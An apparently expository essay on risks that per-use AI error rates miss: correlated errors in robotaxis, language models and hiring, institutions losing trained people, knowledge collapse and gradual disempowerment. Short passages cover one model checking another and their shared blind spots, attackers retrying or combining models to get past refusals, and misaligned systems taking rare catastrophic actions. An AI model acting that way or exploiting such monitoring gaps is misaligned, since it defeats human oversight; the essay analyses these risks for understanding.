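Suppose a system makes *N* decisions, each with a probability *p* of being wrong, and the errors in any two decisions have a correlation of *ρ*. If *ρ* is 0, one error is no guide to whether another will occur. If it is 1, all the decisions are right or wrong together. The expected number of errors is *Np* in either case, but the variance, which measures how far the number tends to stray from that average, is

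variance = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

Each decision contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, and each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of decisions adds *ρp*(1 − *p*). Because there are so many pairs, even a very weak correlation matters. For 10,000 decisions with a 1 per cent error rate, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is as follows:

| Correlation | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
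|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

The number of errors can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 315 around an average of 100 means many days with few errors and a few days with very many. If the system makes 10,000 decisions a day, one pattern that fits is ten days with no errors and an eleventh with 1,100. Suppose a city's emergency services can deal with 200 errors a day. They could handle all of them if 100 came every day, but in the clustered pattern they would miss 900 of every 1,100.

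The average and correlation would be almost the same if there were about 90 errors on nearly every day but all 10,000 decisions were wrong on one day in 1,000. So knowing both *p* and *ρ* isn't enough to work out how bad the worst day could be.

Correlation between errors also weakens the evidence for the error rate. With a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 decisions provide about as much information as 10 independent ones, since 10,000 / (1 + 9,999 × 0.1) is about 10. The rule of three and the intervals for Waymo's crash rates assume independence, which is reasonable for ordinary crashes because they happen on different streets on different days. But millions of miles in normal conditions are weak evidence about an event that affects every car in a city at once.

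### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune (2025) reported. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that they can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some were left waiting in streets that were already jammed.

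In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Few people would notice that many stoppages if they were spread over a year, at four or five a day across the city. But these happened during a single outage, and they got in the way of the people responding to it. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

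Waymo's helpline for emergency crews was also overwhelmed. In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's emergency management director said dispatchers called it 31 times. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes one dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold.

It makes sense for a single car to ask for help at a junction where the traffic lights are out. But all the cars relied on the same remote staff, who couldn't help them all at once. If staff can answer 200 requests an hour and 300 arrive each hour, the queue grows by 100 an hour, however good each answer is. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted in an analysis that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car separately.

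Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of failed traffic lights, which affected human drivers too. That is probably fair, but the same weakness would be more dangerous in a larger disaster. Axios warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake, flood or fire. The same disaster would both stop the cars and leave people needing ambulances. If a patient died because a stopped robotaxi blocked an ambulance, Waymo's injury crash rate would not include the death, because the car hadn't crashed.

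### Errors that language models share

Copies of one model share its weaknesses. Using models from different companies may not fully solve this, because different models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33 per cent. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

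Models should be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would produce, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. The more worrying result is that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

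Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel of models that vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that *k* correlated votes are worth is

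effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

which contains the same factor as the variance formula. For the nine models it comes to about 2.2, and with this correlation no panel, however large, could be worth more than 1/0.39, or 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The best single model did about as well as the panel or better in every test.

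Even estimates based on the average correlation between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair predicted 2.3 per cent. Seventeen is a small number, and a few mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern. But the two patterns of 10,000 decisions also showed that correlations between pairs don't determine how often everything fails together.

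This matters for safety because companies often use one model to check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that both accept the same false claim as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts. If one accepts 10 per cent and the other 5 per cent, independent errors would let 0.5 per cent past both. With a correlation of 0.36 the figure is 2.9 per cent, nearly six times as high.

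Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example, that would reduce the share of false claims that go undetected to 2.2 per cent. The benefit in their data was smaller still. They used two methods to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one method and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with the other. The checker's accuracy mattered more than which company made it.

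These correlations are between different models' answers to the same question, while the one in the traffic example is between different decisions on the same day. A figure such as 0.39 therefore can't be used directly in the variance formula to predict how a fleet will behave.

### One applicant, ten rejections

In hiring, correlated errors can all affect the same person. Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a vendor whose algorithms score applicants on how they play a set of online games. On average, the algorithms did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applications, and employers usually reject people who are not recommended.

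If each position rejected people independently at that rate, about 3 per cent of those who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would about 1 in 6,000 of those who applied to ten. The real figures were 10 per cent and 4 per cent. Part of the gap arises because some positions reject far more people than others, but the real figures were still higher than expected when the researchers used each position's own rejection rate. One likely reason is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad performance can affect every application made in that time.

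A rejection is not necessarily an error, and the study has no record of who would have been good at the job. Some people may have been unsuited to all ten positions, but not to every job. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, even the least successful got 52 recommendations.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections were spread across the applicants about as they would be if each company had decided independently. But the experimenters had made the applicants about equally attractive, which removed the main reason for employers to agree. The comparison therefore doesn't show that human recruiters would judge real applicants independently.

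Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is mistaken. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whether the employers share an algorithm or use 90 different ones. When Kim and colleagues simulated such a market, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better if employers shared one model. Sending 30 applications instead of one doubled a person's chance of a job under the shared model, but multiplied it by seven when employers chose at random. A shared model therefore puts people who lack the time to apply everywhere at less of a disadvantage.

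The argument about numbers is right for a single round of hiring. Over many rounds, the same ten people might be left without a job each time. Ten people out of work for a year lose as many working months in total as 120 people out of work for a month, but the long spells probably do more damage to savings and health. Reporting the overall effect only as an unemployment rate would hide this difference.

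### A better algorithm and worse hires

Monoculture could also make employers worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that two firms can each have good reason to adopt a more accurate algorithm and still hire weaker candidates than if neither had. In their model, the firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm relies on the same ranking as the first, with the same mistakes, whereas separate human rankings would give it an independent judgment of the remaining candidates.

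Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to an employer. A human ranking is correct 60 per cent of the time and the algorithm's ranking 63 per cent of the time. Otherwise the order is random. Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet the two hires are worth an average total of 2.64 if the firms use separate human rankings, and 2.63 if both use the algorithm.

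The loss is tiny, and in this example it appears only if the algorithm is correct between 62.5 and 64 per cent of the time. Above 64 per cent, both firms gain from sharing it. The theorem proves that a more accurate tool can make the overall result worse, but not that this happens often or does much harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

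### Finding and fixing a shared error

The main advantage of a shared error is that whoever finds it can fix it for everyone. After the power cut, Waymo began sending its whole fleet an update with information about regional outages, so that the cars would cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. A human driver who learned the same lesson that evening could not pass it on to every other driver.

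But each fix deals with the cause engineers know about. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos became stranded in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and had to be towed (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several caused traffic jams in November because they couldn't get through flooded streets. An update can also put a new error into every car at once.

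Human errors are correlated too, because people learn from the same teachers and follow the same fashions. For decades in the twentieth century, many doctors and childcare books told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which raises the risk of cot death. Correcting that advice took public campaigns and years of persuasion. Kohli estimated that ten people judging the sentence pairs were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, well below the models' 0.33 to 0.39 on the same tests. The human figure may be too low, because the majority view defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people shared would have counted as correct.

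Hedden and Raghavan argue that bias, too, is easier to find and remove when everyone uses one algorithm, but that depends on someone examining the right data. Across all positions, the vendor pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of applications from Black people and 58.3 per cent of those from white people, a ratio of 0.90. American guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, so pymetrics appeared to pass. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, they found that the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in 10.6 per cent of positions.

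Anyone in San Francisco could see the stalled robotaxis, and Waymo announced changes within days. But an employer sees only its own rejections, so the ten employers that turned down the same applicant could not have known about each other's decisions. The researchers found the repeated rejections because the vendor gave them its records.

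## How institutions change around AI systems

After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo could fix its cars with a software update. An organisation that has rearranged itself around an AI system can't reverse the change as easily, because the people who knew how to do the work may have left. It can lose those people even if the system never makes a mistake.

Imagine a law firm where junior lawyers check contracts. It buys an AI system that works faster and misses fewer risky clauses, so the partners give it the contracts and almost stop hiring juniors. But juniors also learned how deals go wrong by checking contracts, and partners learned which juniors had good judgement. Nobody had listed these as purposes of the job, so nobody finds another way to achieve them. Fifteen years later, the partners are retiring and few people are ready to take over. To train juniors again, the firm needs experienced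 lawyers with time to teach and clients who will pay for slower work, and it must accept higher costs than its competitors for several years.

A per-use comparison would favour the system in each of those years because it checks contracts better. The loss also differs from individual deskilling. Every lawyer still at the firm may be as good as ever, but the firm lacks the people it would otherwise have trained.

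### Entry-level jobs as training

Such a shortage can stay hidden for years. Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior members who each serve for 25 years. Every year 40 retire, and 40 juniors who have completed eight years of training replace them. Employers then halve their intake of juniors. The number of seniors stays at 1,000 for eight years and then falls by 20 a year. If employers notice in year 12, when 920 seniors remain, and immediately restore the old intake, the number still falls to 760 by year 20, because the new juniors need eight years of training. It doesn't return to 1,000 until year 45, unless employers train more juniors than before. By then AI might do so much of the senior work that 760 people are enough, but employers would be relying on that when they cut the intake.

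Employers may have begun to hire fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and it remained when the economists left out technology firms, which had hired too many people during the pandemic.

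*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, 2025) reports a similar pattern across 285,000 American firms. Junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI compared with firms that didn't, mainly because the adopters hired fewer juniors. A training route would be expected to close this way, since no one has to be dismissed. However, the firms that chose to adopt AI may have had other reasons to cut junior hiring.

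Danish data suggest otherwise. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1 per cent. Their data end in 2024, when AI systems could do much less, and an average over all workers could hide a fall among the youngest. None of the three studies measured training. They can show that employers are hiring fewer beginners, but a future shortage of experts in a profession is still a forecast.

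### Mathematics

In mathematics, AI systems now produce work that is almost free of errors, but many mathematicians think it could damage their field. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45 per cent of the papers came with code that lets a computer check every step of the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

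Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that 25 Fields Medal winners had already objected in September, a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), accepts that AI can solve major problems but calls problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of understanding.

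The proxy worked because a mathematician who solved a famous problem had nearly always found a new idea along the way. Others then gave talks about the idea, simplified it and connected it to what they knew, until a student could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors also chose problems for students to develop their skills. An AI system can produce a solution without any of this. The medallists fear that true statements will arrive faster than anyone can absorb them, and that the "human transmission chain between mathematicians" will break.

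*Math after AI* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, explains that solving an open problem is the easiest way to verify that work is both new and interesting. A hiring committee can see that a candidate has settled a 40-year-old conjecture, but would find it hard to measure how much the candidate has helped others understand. Once an AI system can settle the conjecture, the committee can no longer rely on that test, and the candidate's contribution to others' understanding, which it wanted to assess, is still as hard to measure.

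The October release contained 722 manuscripts. If a specialist needed two weeks to work through each one, a time chosen only for illustration, the whole set would take one person about 28 years. Checking the proofs by computer wouldn't shorten this much, because the specialist would be reading to find out which ideas are worth keeping.

### Replies to the medallists

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the objections will seem weaker over time. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up thousands of pages, more than anyone can fully absorb.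 He compares this to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge and which nobody minds leaving to satellites now.

The longitude comparison works for people who need only the answer, such as an engineer who can safely use a theorem that a computer has checked. The comparison works less well for people who decide what to study next. New mathematical questions have usually come from people who understood the old ones, whereas the next voyage is possible even if the sailor doesn't understand navigation. This difference will matter less if AI systems also learn to ask good questions and explain the answers.

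M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich who wrote the other response, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they blame the wrong party. Universities rewarded mathematicians for how many papers they wrote long before AI could write any. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. His criticism supports the idea that institutions can drift from their purposes, and suggests that mathematics had begun to do so before AI was involved. It also suggests that mathematicians could remedy this themselves by rewarding exposition, teaching and new proofs of old results.

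András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, admits that he fears for his own job, but says that mathematicians often confuse this fear with the question of what research is for. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues for preserving people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, and against preserving unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working. The medallists would probably agree that the ability should be preserved. They disagree with him over whether it can survive without unsolved problems, since most mathematicians acquired it by working on them.

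### Who gets the credit

AI has already unsettled authorship, a smaller institution within mathematics. An author's name on a paper serves at least three purposes: giving credit, identifying who will answer for mistakes, and helping departments decide whom to hire. One name could serve all three as long as the person who found the proof also wrote the paper.

OpenAI's technical paper on the Erdős unit distance problem lists only the company as its author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI defended this by arguing that the whole company had contributed, so it would be wrong to single out the people who happened to prompt the model and check the proof. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, accepts his argument for that paper but notes that most publishers refuse to list AI tools as authors because a tool can't take responsibility for the work.

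By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Quanta found three authorship conventions in use: OpenAI signs papers as a company, Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, and the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* reserves authorship for humans. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the declaration, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

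Even with these conventions, a department can't learn as much about a candidate from authorship as it once could. If a young mathematician has five papers and AI contributed to all of them, the list doesn't show what that person can do alone. A department could hold longer interviews or ask candidates to explain their proofs at a blackboard, but this takes more work than counting papers.

### How mathematicians are adapting

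Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the warning "If we don't adapt, there's just no more math in 50 years." Some adaptation has been quick. In August, students at the California Institute of Technology planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems, and asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits. Anthropic agreed, and OpenAI matched the amount. Thousands of people soon signed an open letter against the event.

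The two sides then met, and one of the letter's signatories suggested looking for new proofs of old results instead. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the organisers adopted the idea and began listing proofs that are long and hard to follow, including one of more than 250 pages. Teams would have 40 hours to work on the problems, and some would then spend two months revising and writing up their results with mentors. Both AI companies withdrew as sponsors, and a trading firm and a non-profit led by Terence Tao took over. The new format uses the same technology but rewards understanding, the change Doğan said the medallists should have demanded.

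Other responses are less independent of the companies. In October, the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics, launched a $15 million programme that includes workshops on standards for evaluating AI. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI are co-funding the programme, so they are helping to pay for the rules on using their own products. Torres also describes a public hub where mathematicians revise OpenAI's October write-ups and add missing citations. The hub is a good way to turn correct proofs into shared knowledge, but mathematicians now do the slow part of the work on problems a company chose.

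### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

Mathematicians can see the manuscripts piling up, but the change may be less visible in other fields, where people who get an answer from AI may stop telling each other what they have learned. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built an economic model of this in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. A programmer, for instance, has to know how a language handles memory and what is wrong with the program at hand.

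People who work on their own problems learn about them and, in doing so, add a little to what everyone knows. Most of the benefit of that addition goes to others, so they don't consider it when they decide how hard to work. An AI system that gives good advice about their particular case gives them less reason to make that effort. Each person then makes better decisions today, but the community adds less to the knowledge that everyone will need later.

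A simplified example shows how this can end in collapse. Suppose a tenth of what a community knows goes out of date every year, and its members add an equal amount of new knowledge. If AI halves the amount they add and nothing else changes, the stock of knowledge shrinks to half its old level and stays there. But general knowledge also helps people learn more from their effort, as when a programmer who understands the language learns more from each bug. So as the stock shrinks, people have less reason to add to it. If they add only 5 per cent of what remains each year while 10 per cent goes out of date, the stock halves in about 14 years and keeps shrinking towards zero.

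In the full model, a collapse happens only if people readily cut their effort and the AI's advice is accurate beyond a certain threshold. Above that threshold, a more accurate system can leave people worse off in the long run. Measuring error rates could not detect this harm, because it comes from the system's accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help in the model and make a collapse less likely.

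The result depends on the assumption that general knowledge comes from human effort. But an AI system can also add to general knowledge if its owner publishes what it finds, as OpenAI did with its proofs. A chatbot that fixes a bug in a private conversation usually adds nothing that other people can read.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) measures the first step on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. It compares Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then of little use. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to these sites.

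The fall in questions may have done harm, because it doesn't seem to have been limited to trivial ones. Experienced users cut their posts about as much as beginners did. If only weak posts had disappeared, the average rating should have risen, but it didn't. The comparison sites help rule out a worldwide loss of interest in such forums, though Stack Overflow had problems of its own, including a reputation for being unfriendly to newcomers.

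Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also found a decline at Stack Overflow but none in programming communities on Reddit, where people come partly for the company. Forums that people value for more than answers may therefore survive when a better source of answers appears. Both studies are evidence that people contribute less in public, but neither measured how much programmers know, so the collapse in the model remains a possibility.

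### Gradual disempowerment

The law firm and Stack Overflow both lost a by-product of needing people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the economy, culture and the state. It argues that these institutions serve people's interests partly because people vote, buy things and protest, and partly because the institutions need people's work to run. The influence people have through their work is easy to underestimate because nobody has seen a modern society without it. If AI replaces people in most roles, that influence disappears, and voting and buying become weaker too, because people have less money and leverage.

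Kulveit and colleagues believe that the adoption of AI systems could lead to a permanent loss of human control over society and, at worst, human extinction, even if no system disobeys anyone. A company's system may cut costs as instructed, a ministry's may process claims correctly, and a chatbot may be as kind as its user wants. The people in charge adopt each one because it works, and those who refuse lose out to competitors. The conclusion depends on every premise, so each is worth testing separately.

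The paper argues that institutions serve people because they need them. Its main evidence is the rentier state, a government that relies less on taxing its citizens because it has other income, such as oil revenue. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay no tax have a weaker claim to be heard. By contrast, states that needed educated workers and willing soldiers often extended schooling and political rights.

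The evidence on oil is disputed. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found that they did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do well in many countries despite contributing little labour, because they vote and younger people expect to grow old. These cases suggest strong institutions can outlast the need that helped create them. But Norway still needs its teachers, soldiers and taxpayers, and pensioners live among workers who support them, so neither case shows what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone.

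**Will AI replace most human work?** Wages have made up around 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, through electrification and the arrival of computers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be different because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly every kind of thinking. The stable wage share is good evidence about the effects of narrow machines, but weak evidence about a machine that can also do the more complex tasks.

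**Could people keep control through ownership, taxes and votes?** If AI makes a society rich, everyone could own shares in the companies, or the government could tax the companies and pay people an income. Suppose wages fall from 60 to 10 of every 100 units of national income and the government pays out the missing 50. People have as much money as before, but five-sixths of it now depends on a political decision, whereas all of it used to come from employers who needed them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that solving the economic problem through the state in this way shifts the burden onto the state and gives it more power over its citizens.

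Shares would be safer than a payment, as long as property rights hold. The paper cites the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. But hardly anyone regrets the aristocracy's decline, so Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, suggests that a peaceful loss of human power might also be good from an impartial point of view.

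Barnett's comparison is a fair answer to the claim that losing relative power is always a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues themselves distinguish between people who remain comfortable but have little influence and people who can no longer afford food or land. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, under laws that continued to protect them and in an economy that still fed everyone. The dispute is about whether people would have the same protection in an economy that AI systems dominate.

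Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one area to spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can lobby the government and shape public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. Culture would also lose a safeguard. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, calls this point about culture a great one.

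Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and resist, and that a society that slid towards disaster without serious conflict would be unlike any in history. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

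The Mathathon is a small example of the resistance Jedlička describes. Thousands of people objected, and the organisers changed the event within weeks. But they lost only some sponsorship by doing so, and no rival university gained an advantage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition will wear resistance down, because a country that limits AI falls behind others in wealth and military strength. They also expect AI to make police and armies less dependent on people who might refuse an order. Jedlička is right that the paper gives too little weight to conflict, but adding conflict makes the future harder to predict and doesn't guarantee that the people who resist will win.

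The strongest part of the argument identifies a protection that people have never had to defend deliberately. Its prediction that every other protection will fail is the weakest part. Some of the argument can be checked over time. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions made by AI, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand their own laws.

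### How much time there is to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect these changes to be slow enough for people to steer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing an AI method from building products that use it, and both from the much slower work of reorganising institutions to benefit from those products. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings, production lines and worker training. Narayanan and Kapoor count inequality, job losses in particular occupations and the concentration of power among AI's risks, but they think societies can deal with these much as they have dealt with the risks of earlier technologies.

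AI has improved a great deal since then. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call it transformative, expect its capabilities to keep growing quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable answer and its performance on open-ended ones. They call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

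Mathematics was well suited to adopting AI quickly, because a computer can check a proof and a mathematician needs no new building to use AI. Within months of the big advances, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed an AI contribution. Hospitals and ministries will probably take much longer, because they have regulations, old computer systems and less obvious right answers. The speed in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to the rest of society, but it shows that an institution can have only months to adapt when its work is easy to check.

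Institutions also don't always control how fast they change. American courts never decided to adopt chatbots, but plaintiffs without lawyers began using them, and the number of cases filed without a lawyer rose by more than half. A firm may likewise have to adopt AI as fast as its quickest competitor, a pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Slow change also has a drawback because people may not notice it. In the profession with 1,000 senior members, nothing seemed wrong to employers for eight years. They could have restored the intake of juniors in that time, but they would have seen the need only by looking at the number of juniors.

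## Which risks of advanced AI each approach can detect

A profession that stops training juniors can have an excellent error rate every year until its experts run out. When a robotaxi injures a pedestrian, on the other hand, the crash appears in the company's statistics within months. Whether a per-use comparison can detect a risk depends on how the harm comes about, and the comparison is enough by itself only if five conditions hold:

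- The harm occurs within a single use. A missed tumour meets this condition, but a friendship that fades over a year of evenings with a chatbot does not.
- Someone can count the harm. An airbag leaves a record when it goes off, whereas a false belief that a user never mentions again leaves none.
- Errors are independent, so the average is a fair guide to the worst day.
- The damage from one error is limited, and society can recover from it. A fatal crash is final for the victim, but the company can still correct its software before the next one.
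- Exposure is roughly fixed, so a lower error rate means fewer errors in total.

Robotaxi crashes come close to meeting all five conditions. Exposure is growing, but the injury crash rate is 82 per cent below the human rate, which leaves a lot of room for that growth. Other risks of advanced AI fit the conditions less well, especially those from misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend.

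| Condition | Routine mistakes | Misuse | Rare catastrophic action by a misaligned system | Gradual loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm within a single use | Usually | Often not | Perhaps | No |
| Someone can count it | Usually | Partly, since misusers hide | No, too rare | No agreed unit |
| Independent errors | Mostly | No, attackers copy what works | No, copies share the same aims | No, competitors copy each other |
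| Limited, reversible damage | Usually | Sometimes | No | Perhaps not |
| Roughly fixed exposure | No, but easy to correct for | No | No | No, growing use is the cause |
| Can the overall effect reveal it? | Yes, but slowly | If attacks are common enough | Not in advance | In principle |

Measuring the error rate per use works well for detecting routine mistakes, such as a wrong dose or a bug in a program, as long as evaluators account for growth in use. It works worst for gradual disempowerment, which could come about through systems that do exactly what people ask.

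### Misuse

An error rate is a poor guide to misuse because people who want to do harm choose what to ask. Suppose a chatbot refuses 99.9 per cent of harmful requests. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If only one conversation in a million is such an attempt, the chatbot gives a harmful answer in only one in a billion conversations. This very low rate is almost no guide to what a few dangerous users could achieve.

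A harmful project may not require a harmful answer from any model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) showed that attackers can combine individually safe models to complete tasks that none of them could reliably do alone.

Developers judge some kinds of misuse by asking what people could do without the system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document on the model's safety tests, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

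*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the tests of the next version, quotes results from an exercise in which 13 of 16 participants in one biology scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. These are opinions about what would have happened without the model, and a second group working without it would have provided better evidence.

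### One catastrophe in a billion uses

Some events must not happen even once. If each use has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *N* uses is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

or about 1 − e^(−*pN*) when *p* is small. At one in a billion per use, a billion uses bring a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe. A chatbot with 100 million users who each have ten conversations a day would reach a billion uses in a day.

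| Probability per use | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a billion uses | Failure-free trials needed to show the rate is no higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | over 99.9% | 300 million |
| 1 in a billion | 63% | 3 billion |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10% | 30 billion |
| 1 in 100 billion | 1% | 300 billion |

The last column uses the rule of three. Three billion trials without a failure would still be consistent with a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe in the next billion uses. A developer would need 300 billion trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the chance was no more than 1 per cent.

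The trials would also have to resemble real use without putting anyone in danger. Waymo can measure its death rate by driving 2 billion miles and counting the deaths, but nobody could accept measuring the rate of catastrophes by waiting for several to happen.

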